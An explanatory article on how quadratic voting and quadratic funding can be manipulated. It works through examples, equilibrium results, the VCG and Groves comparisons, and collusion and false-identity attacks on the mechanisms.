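# Strategic manipulation of quadratic voting and quadratic funding

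## Quadratic voting, quadratic funding and what counts as manipulation

Quadratic voting (QV) and quadratic funding (QF) are rules for making group decisions when some members care much more about the result than others. Under QV, voters buy votes on an issue, paying v squared for v votes. Under QF, people donate to projects, and a sponsor tops up the donations so that each project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of what each donor gave. Economists proposed both rules to get people to show how strongly they care. Manipulation, roughly, is buying votes or donating in amounts that misstate that strength to benefit oneself.

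Ordinary majority voting doesn't record how strongly voters feel. Posner and Weyl (2015), in *Voting Squared*, imagine a park that 10,000 residents value at $100 each and that 11,000 others would pay $2 each to avoid. The majority blocks it, although the park would leave the town $978,000 better off. Asking people what the park is worth to them doesn't help, because someone who would pay only $10 can say $100 without having to pay anything.

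A person's *value* is the amount of money they would pay to get their preferred outcome instead of the other. The choice with the larger total value maximises *utilitarian welfare*, the standard used in most of the theory of QV and QF. This standard counts a rich person's dollar the same as a poor person's, so it does not address fairness between them.

### The voting rule

On a yes-or-no question, each person buys any number of votes for or against, v votes cost v², and the side with more votes wins. The organiser then hands the money back. In the exact version, which Weyl (2015), in *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting*, sets out, each voter pays v² and receives an equal share of what the *others* paid, so nobody can raise her own refund by spending more. (Posner and Weyl share the pot among everyone, the payer included. In a large electorate the difference is negligible.)

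The cost is squared so that the price of one more vote rises linearly with the number already bought. The first vote costs $1, the second adds $3 and the third adds $5. A self-interested voter keeps buying until that price equals what a further vote is worth to her, which is her value w multiplied by her *pivotality* q, the chance, as she sees it, that the vote changes the outcome. She chooses the number of votes v that maximizes qwv − v², which gives v = qw/2. If every voter has the same q, a voter with twice the value buys twice the votes, and the side with the larger total value wins.

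Posner and Weyl work through a group of thirty. Ten people, represented by Anne, each gain $1,600 from a project. Ten like Bruce lose $800 each, and ten like Carla lose $400 each. All of them put the chance that one more vote is decisive at one in a hundred (an assumption of the example, not something derived from it). Then:

| | Value | Votes each | Price each | Votes from the ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
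| Anne's group | $1,600 for | 8 | $64 | 80 for |
| Bruce's group | $800 against | 4 | $16 | 40 against |
| Carla's group | $400 against | 2 | $4 | 20 against |

The project passes by 80 votes to 60. Its supporters value it at $16,000 in total and its opponents would pay $12,000 to stop it, so passing it is the right decision by the utilitarian standard. A majority vote would have rejected it, twenty to ten.

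In another of Posner and Weyl's examples, votes instead cost a flat $1 each. One supporter stands to gain $1,000, each opponent stands to lose $50, and each vote shifts the odds by one percentage point. A vote is then worth $10 to the supporter and 50 cents to an opponent. The supporter buys many votes and the opponents buy none, even when there are more than twenty opponents and so the project does more harm than good.

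Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Quadratic Voting*, compare pricing rules under which v votes cost v to the power a, with a greater than 1. Voters who share the same pivotality then buy votes in proportion to their value raised to the power 1/(a − 1). At a = 2 that exponent is 1, so votes are proportional to value. As a falls towards 1, the exponent grows without limit and the voter with the strongest preference outweighs everyone else. As a rises, the exponent shrinks towards zero and the result approaches majority rule, with everyone buying one vote. They prove that, given shared pivotality, only quadratic pricing picks the side with the greater total value for every possible set of values.

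### The funding rule

QF deals with public goods: things such as free software or a local newspaper that benefit many people whether or not they have paid. Write c₁, c₂ and so on for the individual donations to a project. The project receives

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + √c₃ + …)²

Suppose three people give $1, $4 and $9. The square roots of their donations, 1, 2 and 3, add up to 6, so the project gets 6 squared, or $36. The donors gave $14 of that, and the other $22 is a subsidy from the sponsor's money, the *matching pool*. If one person had given the whole $14, the project would have received $14 and no subsidy. If every donor gives $1, ten donors bring in $100 and a hundred donors bring in $10,000.

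The large subsidy in quadratic funding (QF) is meant to correct the underfunding that plain donations produce. With plain donations, each person gives only until another dollar to the project is worth a dollar to her, ignoring the benefit to everyone else. If a hundred people benefit equally, giving stops when the next dollar would still be worth $100 to them together. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018) prove in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* that under QF, selfish donors bring a project's funding to the point where the last dollar is worth exactly one dollar to all of them combined. The proof assumes that donors ignore the cost of the subsidy and that the sponsor can pay whatever the formula requires.

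### Where the rules came from

The idea of squaring the price predates the terms "quadratic voting" and "quadratic funding". In *Optimal Allocation of Public Goods*, Ledyard and Groves (1977) designed a tax scheme for deciding how much of a public good to provide, and claimed that it would be in consumers' own interest to reveal their true preferences. Their follow-up, *The Existence of Efficient and Incentive Compatible Equilibria with Public Goods* (1980), restated the result conditionally. If consumers settle into a particular kind of equilibrium, the outcome is Pareto optimal, meaning that nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. This is a much weaker result than a guarantee that honesty pays in all circumstances.

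Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser arrived at a quadratic rule by a different route in 1979. *Efficient Collective Decision-Making, Marginal Cost Pricing, and Quadratic Voting* (Tideman and Plassmann, 2016) describes their scheme in detail. The government proposes quantities of several public goods, and each citizen spends a fixed budget of points to push those quantities up or down. Each push equals the square root of the points spent on it. The government revises its proposal and asks again until the pushes cancel out.

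Glen Weyl proposed the version of quadratic voting (QV) for yes-or-no decisions in 2012, as "Quadratic Vote Buying", and later proved with the statistician Steven Lalley that it works nearly perfectly in large electorates under certain assumptions. Jacob Goeree and Jingjing Zhang independently developed a similar mechanism. Some versions of QV replace money with vote credits. Each person gets the same fixed number of credits and can spend them only on votes.

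QV needs somebody to write the question on the ballot. Buterin and colleagues wanted a rule that would let anyone propose a project at any time and let a group of supporters form around it, so they designed QF, which they called "Quadratic Finance".

### Honest reporting when nobody states a value

Economists call a rule *strategyproof* when honest reporting is best for each person whatever the others do. The standard example is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, in which people state how much they value each outcome and each pays an amount equal to the loss their statement imposes on the others.

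Equilibrium is a weaker standard. In a *Nash equilibrium*, each person's choice is best given the others' actual choices. This suits settings where people know a lot about one another, which Buterin and colleagues assume in their basic model, though they think this assumption matters little. Voters in a large election don't know each other's values, so *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (Lalley and Weyl, 2018) uses a *Bayes-Nash equilibrium*. Each voter knows her own value and the distribution from which everyone's values come. A strategy specifies how many votes to buy at each possible value, and in equilibrium no voter could do better on average by changing her strategy while the others keep theirs.

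Under both QV and QF, a participant's best strategy depends on what the others do, so neither rule is strategyproof in the strict sense. The formula v = qw/2 shows this for voting, because q depends on how the others vote. Under QF, the most useful donation depends on what other donors give. The interesting questions are therefore how far self-interest leads people to depart from honesty and how much damage this does.

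Nobody states a value under either rule, so honesty needs another benchmark. Anne buys eight votes for $64, and neither number is the $1,600 that the project is worth to her. As Tideman and Plassmann point out, QV gives voters a reason to announce a number *proportional* to their value, with the same constant of proportionality for everyone, so long as they all hold the same beliefs. The benchmark of honest reporting in QV is therefore *proportional voting*, in which every voter buys votes in the same proportion to value. The size of the constant does not affect which side wins. If all thirty people in the example had bought half as many votes, the same side would have won, 40 to 30.

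Whether a voter is misreporting therefore depends on how many votes others buy. Eight votes from Anne are honest if Bruce buys four and an exaggeration if he buys two. Suppose only Anne's group had thought that one more vote had a one in two hundred chance of being decisive. Each of its members would have bought four votes, and the project would have lost by 40 to 60, even though nobody lied and everyone acted sensibly on their own beliefs. Lalley and Weyl concede that the simple case for QV assumes equal pivotality, which is strictly false in the equilibria they study, but they show that it is nearly true for most voters when the electorate is large.

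Under QF, a donation reveals a donor's preference when her share of the sum of square roots equals what one more dollar of funding for the project is worth to her. In the earlier example, the square roots of the $1, $4 and $9 donations make up one sixth, one third and one half of the total, so honest donors giving those amounts would value another dollar of funding at about 17, 33 and 50 cents. These values add up to a dollar, which is the condition for the right level of funding. A donor misreports when she gives more or less than the amount that would make her share match her value.

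A departure from these benchmarks can be an innocent mistake, but it counts as manipulation when the person or group expects to gain by it. The manipulator's gain is distinct from the loss to everybody. For example, a voter may save a few dollars by buying too few votes without changing any decision.

### Measuring the loss

For the loss to everybody, Lalley and Weyl use a measure called *expected inefficiency*. Let U be the sum of all voters' values, counted as positive for one side and negative for the other, and let the outcome be +1 or −1 according to which side wins. Then

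EI = 1/2 − E[U × outcome] / (2 E|U|)

where E stands for the average over all the electorates that chance might produce. If the winner is always the side with the larger total value, U × outcome equals |U| every time and EI is 0. If the wrong side always wins, EI is 1. Tossing a coin gives one half. Payments don't enter the formula, and under the refund rule one voter's payment is other voters' income anyway.

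The measure weighs mistakes by what is at stake. Imagine ten decisions, nine with a net stake of $100 and one with a net stake of $10, and a rule that gets only the small one wrong. It has failed one time in ten, yet its inefficiency is 10/910, or about 1.1%. A low figure is thus compatible with fairly frequent errors in close contests. (In their proofs Lalley and Weyl also let the outcome slide smoothly between −1 and +1 when the vote is nearly tied, mostly for mathematical convenience.)

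In Lalley and Weyl's model, a voter gains u if her side wins and loses u if it doesn't, so the difference between the two outcomes is worth 2u to her. Value as defined above is this whole difference, so Anne's $1,600 would enter their equations as u = 800. Expected inefficiency is the same either way because the factor of two cancels, but formulas for how many votes a person buys need to be adjusted when switching conventions.

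### Lone voters, coalitions and false identities

A single person can manipulate quadratic voting or quadratic funding under her own name by buying more or fewer votes, or giving more or less, than the benchmark requires. She needs only a belief about what other people will do. Identity checks and bans on side deals don't prevent this, because she has broken no rule.

*Collusion* is several real people coordinating their votes or donations for joint gain. It is attractive because the price of votes is the square of the number bought. One voter who wants 16 votes pays $256. If she recruits three neighbours who don't care about the issue, and each of the four buys 4 votes, the total before refunds is $64, which leaves up to $192 to pay the neighbours. This sort of bribery counts as collusion because the people involved are real and would pass any identity check. Neighbours who each want the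 park and buy votes independently are not colluding.

A person can also use *false identities* in place of real neighbours, acting as several voters or donors. This is often called a Sybil attack. The votes again cost her $64 instead of $256, and she has nobody to pay off. Under QF, if she gives a project $16 in her own name, it receives $16, but if she splits the same money among four invented donors of $4 each, it receives $64. If the funding goes to her, she makes $48. In general, spreading a purchase evenly over k names divides the price of a given number of votes by k, and spreading a donation evenly over k names multiplies the funding by k when nobody else has given.

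Buterin and colleagues distinguish collusion from fraud for practical reasons. Reliable proof of identity would stop fraud that relies on invented donors, but not collusion among recruited ones. Collusion also carries a risk that fraud does not, because recruits can take the bribe and then not deliver.

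## How a single voter gains by buying more or fewer votes

Simple majority voting between two options is strategyproof. A vote for the side you prefer can only help that side, so you never gain by voting the other way. Quadratic voting (QV) for money is not strategyproof even with two options, and an example with three voters is enough to show this.

### Three voters and one motion

Dora would pay $9 to see a motion pass, and Emil would pay $4. Frank would pay $16 to stop it. Their values add up to −$3, so the motion should fail. Suppose each of them buys 0.1 votes per dollar of value. Dora buys 0.9 votes for the motion, Emil buys 0.4 for it, and Frank buys 1.6 against it, so it fails by 0.3 votes.

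If Dora knows how many votes the other two are buying, she can do better by buying just over 1.2 votes, which is enough to beat Frank when added to Emil's 0.4. She pays about $1.44 instead of $0.81, an extra 63 cents for an outcome worth $9 to her. Her refund stays the same because it depends only on what the others pay. Emil gains $4 and Frank loses $16, so the three are $3 worse off in total.

Now suppose Frank would pay only $10 to stop the motion. It should pass, and under proportional voting it does, by 1.3 votes to 1. But Dora can cut her purchase from 0.9 votes to just over 0.6 and still win, paying about 36 cents instead of 81. The decision is still correct this time, but the 45 cents she saves come out of Emil's and Frank's refunds.

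So a voter can gain by overstating or by understating. This does not depend on the figure of 0.1 votes per dollar, which is arbitrary. Dora's best purchase is just over 1.2 votes when the others' votes come to 1.2 against the motion, and just over 0.6 when they come to 0.6 against. It is zero if the others' votes already favour the motion, or if they come to more than 3 against, because three votes cost $9, which is all the motion is worth to her. Under QV, no single purchase is best for her in all of these situations, as one would be under a strategyproof rule.

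The harm can be larger than $3. At 0.1 votes per dollar, Dora's three votes outweigh the votes of opponents who would lose $30 between them, so she can pass a motion that costs the group nearly $21 on balance.

Emil and Frank face the same temptation. When Frank's value is $16, Emil could carry the motion by buying just over 0.7 votes instead of 0.4, and Frank could cut his purchase from 1.6 votes to just over 1.3 and still block it. If all three could see one another's purchases and keep adjusting, they would never settle. The losing side would be wasting money, so it would cut back to zero. The winning side would then cut back to almost nothing, and the losers could then win for a few cents.

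### Buying votes without knowing the other votes

Most voters have to guess what others will buy. Let w be Dora's value and G(v) the chance, as she sees it, that the motion passes if she buys v votes. On average she gets

w·G(v) − v²

plus a refund that she can't influence. At the best v, a little more voting gains her exactly what it costs, so w·G′(v) = 2v, or

v = w·G′(v) / 2

The slope G′(v) is her pivotality, written earlier as q, so this is the formula v = qw/2 again. The derivation brings out something that the short formula hides, which is that pivotality can change with the number of votes she buys. (In the notation of Lalley and Weyl, votes equal u times half the expected slope of the outcome. Since u is half of w and half that slope is q, the two formulas agree.)

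Suppose Dora thinks that the combined vote of Emil and Frank is equally likely to fall anywhere from 2.5 against to 2.5 in favour. She has an even chance of winning if she buys no votes, and each vote she buys adds 20 percentage points to that chance. Her pivotality is therefore 0.2, and her best purchase is 0.9 votes, which is the honest number.

Buying more or fewer votes, which paid when she knew the other votes, now loses her money. Going up to 1.2 votes costs her 63 cents more and raises her chance of winning by six percentage points, which is worth 54 cents. Going down to 0.6 saves her 45 cents but lowers her chance by six points, again worth 54 cents. Either way she is 9 cents worse off. In general, when pivotality is constant, a voter who buys d votes more or fewer than her best number loses d² dollars on average.

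If all three voters think their pivotality is 0.2, each buys 0.1 votes per dollar of value, so the side with the greater total value wins. Economists call this the *price-taking* argument, by analogy with a shopper who is too small to move the market price.

Lalley and Weyl made the analogy exact in a 2015 version of their work. In their model, voters buy influence, meaning changes in the chance of winning, and all face the same price for it in votes. With a pivotality of 0.2, it would take five votes to buy 100 percentage points of influence, and Dora, Emil and Frank buy 18, 8 and 32 points. The total supply of influence is fixed, and the price adjusts until demand matches it. Lalley and Weyl prove that exactly one such equilibrium exists for any smooth cost that rises at an increasing rate with the number of votes. They justify treating the price as given by arguing that in a large election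 a tie is unlikely and one voter can do little to change that likelihood.

The argument holds only if every voter has the same pivotality at the number of votes she ends up buying. If all voters misjudge their pivotality by the same factor, the outcome doesn't change, because everyone's votes scale by that factor. But if Dora alone estimates her pivotality at more than a third above 0.2, she buys over 1.2 votes and the motion wrongly passes.

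Such differences can arise even when voters reason carefully. Weyl points out that when voters are unsure how opinion leans, those on the side expected to lose can reasonably treat their own view as evidence that the contest is closer than it looks, so they buy more votes for each dollar the outcome is worth to them than voters on the favoured side do.

### Why only a quadratic cost works

Suppose v votes cost some other amount c(v). A price-taking voter buys votes until their marginal cost, c′(v), equals qw. Her votes are proportional to w at every w only if c′(v) is proportional to v, which means c(v) = kv² for some constant k. The size of k doesn't affect the result, because doubling it halves everyone's votes.

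Other powers give too much weight either to strong preferences or to weak ones, as the example of the three voters shows. The table compares the relative voting weight for and against the motion.

| Cost of v votes | Votes proportional to | Frank at $16 (should fail) | Frank at $10 (should pass) |
|---|---|---|---|
| v^1.5 | w² | 97 to 256, fails | 97 to 100, wrongly fails |
| v² | w | 13 to 16, fails | 13 to 10, passes |
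| v³ | √w | 5 to 4, wrongly passes | 5 to 3.2, passes |

Lalley and Weyl (2017), in *An Online Appendix to “Quadratic Voting”*, turn this into a general proof. If the cost isn't quadratic, there are two values for which voters don't buy votes in proportion to their values. If voters with one value oppose voters with the other, and the number of voters on each side is chosen so that the total values are nearly equal, the side with slightly less total value can win. For example, when v votes cost v³, a voter with $4 at stake buys only twice as many votes as a voter with $1 at stake, so three $1 voters outvote one $4 voter.

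This uniqueness is specific to the price-taking model. Lalley and Weyl acknowledge that many other pricing rules are also efficient for choosing the quantity of a public good, as in Ledyard and Groves's scheme, if people know one another's preferences.

### The same exaggeration under VCG

Paul Samuelson wrote in 1954 that with public goods, any one person "can hope to snatch some selfish benefit" by departing from the rules. Tideman and Plassmann open their history of quadratic voting with that passage, then describe how the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism removes that benefit.

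Under VCG, Dora, Emil and Frank each state a value, and the motion passes if the total is positive. Anyone whose statement changes the result pays the net loss this causes the others. Suppose the motion is worth $9 to Dora and $4 to Emil, and would cost Frank $16. If everyone is honest, the total is -$3 and the motion fails. Dora can make it pass by stating a little over $12, but she must then pay $12, which is Frank's $16 loss minus Emil's $4 gain. Since the outcome is worth only $9 to her, exaggerating costs her $3, the same amount it costs the group.

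Understating doesn't help her either. If Frank's loss is $10 and she states her value honestly, the motion passes and she pays $6, the difference between Frank's loss and Emil's gain. If she states $6.01, she still pays $6. If she states less than $6, the motion fails, although it was worth $9 to her.

A *Groves scheme* is any payment rule that gives each person the sum of what everyone else says the chosen outcome is worth, plus or minus an amount she can't affect. If she reports her own value truthfully, the organiser chooses the outcome that maximises that value plus her payment, so she can't do better by lying.

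If the extra amount is zero, the organiser has to pay out large sums. When Frank blocks the motion at $16, Dora and Emil each receive $16, or $32 in all, over a decision in which the two sides differ by $3. Edward Clarke's version subtracts what the others would have had if the person had said nothing. Most people then pay nothing, nobody receives anything, and the charges are the VCG payments in the example.

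### The uniqueness theorems

In *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, Laffont and Green (1977) proved that, under certain conditions, Groves schemes are the only mechanisms that lead to Pareto optimal outcomes while giving each person a *dominant strategy*, one that is best whatever the others do. Under those conditions, no other rule can be strategyproof, always pick the right side and have more convenient payments.

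The theorem assumes that a person's wellbeing is her value for the decision plus her money, so that becoming richer or poorer doesn't change what the decision is worth to her. It also assumes that people might hold any preferences, or at least any continuous ones. In *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, Holmström (1979) showed that no other schemes become possible when the organiser can rule some preferences out, so long as the remaining ones are *smoothly connected*. This means that any one of them can change gradually into any other without passing through a preference that has been ruled out. Technically, the path between them must be differentiable, with a bounded rate of change. Every convex set of preferences, meaning one that contains all the weighted averages of its members, satisfies this condition.

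On a yes-or-no question, this requires only that each person's possible values fill an interval, as they do in Lalley and Weyl's model. Suppose Emil and Frank together stand to lose $12 if the motion passes. An efficient rule must pass it exactly when Dora's value is above $12. Her payment can depend on the outcome but not otherwise on her statement, or she would pick the cheapest statement that gives the same outcome. So she faces a single extra charge for getting the motion passed. If the charge were $11, she would exaggerate a value of $11.50, and if it were $13, she would understate a value of $12.50. The charge must therefore be $12, the amount the others lose.

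When there are gaps between the possible values, other payments can also keep voters honest. If everyone knew that Dora's value was either $9 or $20, any charge between those two amounts would give her no reason to lie. Holmström also constructs an exception in which the possible preferences vary continuously but have a kink.

To apply the theorem to QV, suppose a clerk asks each voter for her value and buys 0.1 votes per dollar on her behalf. If the voters are honest, the side with the greater total value always wins. But honesty would be a dominant strategy only if the payments formed a Groves scheme, and they don't. Dora's payment varies with the value she states even when the outcome stays the same, so she can gain by understating it. She can also gain by overstating it, because she can change the outcome for $1.44 when the change does $12 of harm to the others. Whatever number of votes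 the clerk buys per dollar, some voter in some situation will gain by misstating her value.

Majority voting doesn't contradict the theorem, because it isn't efficient. It passes the motion by two votes to one even when Frank would lose $16.

### The budget surplus

To stay strategyproof, VCG collects payments that the group can't keep. When Frank's value is $16, his statement blocks a motion worth $13 to the other two, so he pays $13. The right decision saves the group only $3, so if the organiser destroys the payment, the group would have been better off letting the wrong side win and paying nothing. However, only voters whose own statements change the result pay, and such voters are rare in a large electorate.

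Sharing the surplus equally would give voters a reason to misstate their values. Dora would get a third of Frank's $13 payment, or $4.33. By stating a value of $11 instead of $9, she could raise his payment to $15 and her share to $5, and the motion would still fail.

Tideman and Plassmann describe a partial remedy by the economist Martin Bailey. Each person gets a fraction of the surplus the organiser would have collected without her, an amount she can't influence. With three voters, the fraction is a quarter. Dora would get $1 and Emil $2.25, and $9.75 of Frank's payment would still have to leave the group. They also cite a 1980 proof by Mark Walker that no Groves scheme can guarantee a balanced budget.

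Unlike VCG, QV always balances its budget, because the voters' payments go back to the voters. Lalley and Weyl argue that even a very small group of colluders can exploit VCG, and that its payments are so large and unpredictable that it is hard to run with anything except real money.

### Charging for the average harm

A budget can balance if voters pay for the harm they should *expect* to do instead of the harm they actually do. Kenneth Arrow, and separately Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet, proposed this in 1979 as the *expected externality mechanism*. Each person's payment depends on her own statement and the likely statements of others, but not on what they actually state, so the organiser can divide it among the others without affecting anyone's incentives. However, honesty is now only a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, meaning that it is best on average when the others are honest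 too, but no longer guaranteed to be best whatever they do.

Dora believes that the combined vote of Emil and Frank could fall anywhere from 2.5 against to 2.5 in favour. At 0.1 votes per dollar, their combined value could be anywhere from −$25 to +$25. If she states $9, there is an 18% chance that their value lies between −$9 and zero, in which case her statement changes the result and harms them by $4.50 on average. The expected harm to them is 18% of $4.50, or 81 cents, exactly what she pays for 0.9 votes under QV. If she exaggerates and states $12, the expected harm is 24% of $6, or $1.44, the price of 1.2 votes.

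So for a voter with this belief, QV is the expected externality mechanism. The price of her votes is the average of what she would pay under VCG. Holmström notes that, if people's preferences are suitably independent, every scheme that makes honesty an equilibrium in this weaker sense must match a Groves scheme on average. Dora could profit from exaggerating because she knew the harm would be $12 but still paid a price based on the average.

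Goeree and Zhang (2016), in *One Man, One Bid*, derive quadratic pricing from the expected harm that a voter's bid does to others. In a large electorate, the sum of everyone else's bids follows a bell curve. The curve is nearly flat over the short stretch that one voter can affect, so her chance of changing the result is roughly proportional to her bid. The harm she does if she changes it also grows with her bid, so the expected harm grows roughly with the square of the bid. In their version, with 2n + 1 voters whose values have standard deviation σ, a bid of b costs b²/(2σ√(πn)), and bidding one's true value becomes an equilibrium as the electorate grows.

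To set that price, the organiser has to know how widely the voters' values vary. Tideman and Plassmann explain that Lalley and Weyl's version drops the constant and doesn't require this knowledge, but the resulting votes are only proportional to values. Lalley and Weyl also point out a limit to the resemblance. Expected externality payments become approximately quadratic only when the average value is zero, so that neither side starts out as the favourite. Otherwise they are far from quadratic.

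In very small groups, even voters who know only the general distribution of values don't bid honestly. Goeree and Zhang solve the case of two voters exactly. If values follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1, a voter whose truthful bid would be x should instead bid

√(2(1 − e^(−x²/2)))

When x is 1, 2 or 3, the best bid is 0.89, 1.32 or 1.41. It never exceeds 1.42, however strongly the voter feels, because a bid of that size already beats nearly anything the one opponent would bid. This understatement doesn't change the decision, because the voter who cares more still bids more, and with two voters the higher bid decides the outcome. Once there are eleven voters, their calculations put the best bid close to the truthful one for about 95% of values.

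### In what sense QV is robust

Some papers nevertheless describe QV as resistant to manipulation. Georgescu, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting*, call it "robust against strategic manipulation" in their abstract. For QV's optimality, they cite Lalley and Weyl's price-taking theorem, which assumes that voters agree about pivotality. This result is much weaker than strategyproofness, as other parts of the 2024 paper show.

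They prove that QV with several options violates *no favourite betrayal*, the requirement that a voter never gain by rating another option above her true favourite. Suppose you like X best, then Y, then Z, and the other voters have given X no votes, Y five and Z six. For 2 credits you can make Y win by buying one vote for Y and one against Z. Making X win would take at least 29 credits. Unless you prefer X to Y very strongly, you will rate Y above X.

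Georgescu and colleagues also describe a nearly indifferent voter who learns that somebody else has very strong preferences. Changing the result would be too expensive, so she buys no votes. Like Dora, who cut her purchase to 0.6 votes, she understates her preference because of what she knows about another voter. Georgescu and colleagues show that when all the values are known, a computer can efficiently check whether any voter would gain by changing her votes, so one can't count on manipulation being too hard to calculate.

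"Robust" has other meanings elsewhere. Lalley and Weyl call a pricing rule *robustly optimal* if the right side wins for every set of values and every level of pivotality the voters might share. Weyl uses "robustness" for how little welfare QV loses when voters collude, are unsure about the distribution of values, or misjudge their own influence. These results rest on approximations, and Weyl reports at least 90% confidence in those labelled "claims" and about 75% in those labelled "conjectures". Neither kind of robustness rules out an individual voter gaining by misstating her value.

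A voter can't gain, on average, by abandoning proportional voting if each extra vote improves her chances by the same amount and everyone else faces the same odds. Nearly all voters in a large electorate are close to this position. Their honesty depends on not knowing how the others will vote, so it also depends on how the organiser runs the ballot. If Dora votes last in an open ballot, she can see exactly how many votes she needs.

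## Large electorates and the size of the welfare loss

Lalley and Weyl work out how self-interested people vote in a secret ballot with thousands of voters, where nobody can tell how many votes she needs.

In Lalley and Weyl's model, each of N voters independently draws a value from the same distribution, which all of them know. The distribution has a lowest and a highest possible value, and values near either end are about as likely as any others. Lalley and Weyl look for Bayes-Nash equilibria in which all voters follow the same rule for turning values into votes. At least one such equilibrium exists for any number of voters, and their theorems apply to all such equilibria.

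The results depend on whether the average value is zero, so that neither side starts as the favourite.

### Evenly matched sides

Lalley and Weyl prove that when voters' values average zero, votes get closer to being proportional to value as the electorate grows, and expected inefficiency approaches zero. The number of votes each person buys shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/4), where N is the number of voters.

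The odd exponent comes from a feedback. Suppose everyone buys β votes per dollar of value. The others' combined vote then typically strays from zero by an amount proportional to β√N, and the wider it strays, the less likely one more vote is to decide the result. Pivotality is therefore proportional to 1/(β√N). But β is itself half the pivotality, so β² must be proportional to 1/√N. If σ is the standard deviation of values, a bell-curve approximation gives

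β² = 1 / (2σ√(2πN))

With 10,000 voters and a standard deviation of $100, a voter with $100 at stake buys about 0.45 votes for 20 cents. The winning margin is typically around 45 votes, so overturning it alone would cost a voter about $2,000. With 160,000 voters, she buys half as many votes for 5 cents, and the typical margin doubles. Overturning it would then cost about $8,000, so no single voter has enough at stake to distort the outcome.

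The proof is difficult because votes are never exactly proportional to value, so the average vote can lean slightly to one side even when the average value does not. Lalley and Weyl show that this lean becomes negligible next to the random variation in the vote total. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the inefficiency shrinks like μ₃²/(16σ⁶N), where μ₃ is the average of the cubed values and measures how lopsided the distribution is. An earlier draft of their paper includes an example based on California's 2008 referendum on same-sex marriage, adjusted so that the average value is zero. The formula gives an inefficiency of 4.5% for a community of 101 people and 0.0045% for a city of 100,001.

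Goeree and Zhang prove that majority rule, by contrast, loses a larger share of welfare in a large electorate than in a small one when values are symmetric around zero. For normally distributed values, its expected inefficiency approaches about 10% as the electorate grows.

### Extremists on the losing side

On most questions, one side has more at stake in total, and the equilibrium is then quite different. Suppose a city of a million people votes on a project. The project's value to each voter is spread evenly from a loss of $400 to a gain of $440, so the average gain is $20 and the city as a whole would gain about $20 million.

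If people bought votes at the rate that suits an evenly matched contest, the project would be so far ahead that nobody's vote could matter. Everyone would then buy fewer votes, and the lead would shrink. But it couldn't shrink to 15 votes, because any opponent could then overturn it alone for a little over $225, and about a fifth of the city would lose more than that from the project. All of them would want to buy enough votes to defeat it, so the project would lose heavily, which contradicts the 15-vote lead.

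If the lead were 25 votes, overturning it would cost more than $625, which no opponent would pay. The project would be virtually certain to pass, so supporters would have no reason to keep paying for all those votes. The only lead that can last is about 20 votes, because overturning it costs $400, the most any opponent could be willing to pay.

At that lead, almost everyone buys one millionth of a vote per dollar of value. Even such a tiny purchase makes sense only if the result might be close, which happens only when an opponent tries to overturn the lead single-handedly. So in equilibrium, someone must occasionally try this. Lalley and Weyl call such a person an extremist and the other voters moderates.

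The formula v = qw/2 can be used to calculate how often an extremist must appear. If moderates buy one millionth of a vote for each dollar the outcome is worth to them, their pivotality must be two in a million. If an extremist buys 20 votes for an outcome worth $400, the extremist's pivotality must be one in ten. Moderates face such a close contest only if an extremist exists, so the probability that one exists must be two in a million divided by one in ten, or 1 in 50,000. In general, this probability is the largest possible opposing value divided by N times the average value.

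In this model, the vote goes wrong only when an extremist is present, so expected inefficiency is also about 1 in 50,000. It halves whenever the electorate doubles. The expected loss to the whole city is 1/50,000 of $20 million, or $400, and it stays at $400 however large the city grows.

Real voters won't behave as the equilibrium predicts. A voter is an extremist only if their value lies within a distance of order 1/N² from the end of the range, which in this city means within about two millionths of a cent of $400. Someone who would lose $399.99 buys 0.0004 votes, while someone who would lose $400 buys 20. The deterrence part of the argument is more believable. A lead that one extremist could cheaply overturn gives the other side a reason to buy more votes.

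The theorems and the estimates built on them have different standing:

| | Average value zero | Average value not zero |
|---|---|---|
| Votes per person | Order N^(−1/4), nearly proportional to value (proved) | Order 1/N, nearly proportional except for extremists (proved) |
| Inefficiency goes to zero | Proved | Proved |
| Inefficiency falls like 1/N | Conjectured | Proved if the outcome changes sharply enough at a tie |
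| Size in the California example | About 4.5/N (approximation) | A little over 9/N (approximation) |

If the outcome changes gradually around a tie, the equilibrium may have no extremists, and inefficiency still goes to zero. Lalley and Weyl also believe that the results hold without any smoothing, but they haven't proved it.

The limit on how strongly anyone can feel matters more. When stakes can be enormous, as with incomes, the person most opposed to a measure may feel far more strongly than everyone else. Lalley and Weyl report that in Weyl's rough calculations, for a distribution with a tail like that of US incomes, the inefficiency falls only as 1/√N, where N is the number of voters. It is still several per cent in electorates of many thousands and becomes negligible only in the millions. Weyl estimates it at 0.058% for California.

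Since nearly everyone in a large electorate buys very few votes, the price of small purchases should matter most. Eguia and Xefteris prove that in large societies with unequal wealth, the outcome under a broad family of vote-buying rules depends only on the elasticity of the cost near zero, meaning the percentage by which the cost rises when a voter buys 1% more votes. The lower the elasticity, the more the outcome reflects willingness to pay and the less it reflects the number of supporters. Quadratic pricing has an elasticity of 2, so any rule in that family that is quadratic for small purchases would choose the same outcomes as quadratic voting, however it prices large ones.

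### When the favourite is uncertain

In a large electorate, voters who know the exact distribution of values also know which side ought to win, unless the average value is zero. There would then be little point in holding a vote. Weyl therefore lets the distribution itself be uncertain, which produces an inefficiency that doesn't disappear as the electorate grows.

Suppose a project would gain each supporter $10 and cost each opponent $40, and the share of supporters is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. The project is worth doing only if more than 80% support it. On average it isn't worth doing, so its supporters are the underdogs.

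Voters treat their own opinions as evidence about the level of support, so by Bayes's rule a supporter considers a share near two thirds twice as likely as an opponent does. If ties happen at that share, she thinks her votes are twice as likely to be decisive and buys twice as many for each dollar she has at stake. There are two supporters for each opponent at that share, and together they buy as many votes with $10 each at stake as the opponent buys with $40 at stake. Ties therefore do happen at two thirds, and the project passes with any support above that instead of only above 80%.

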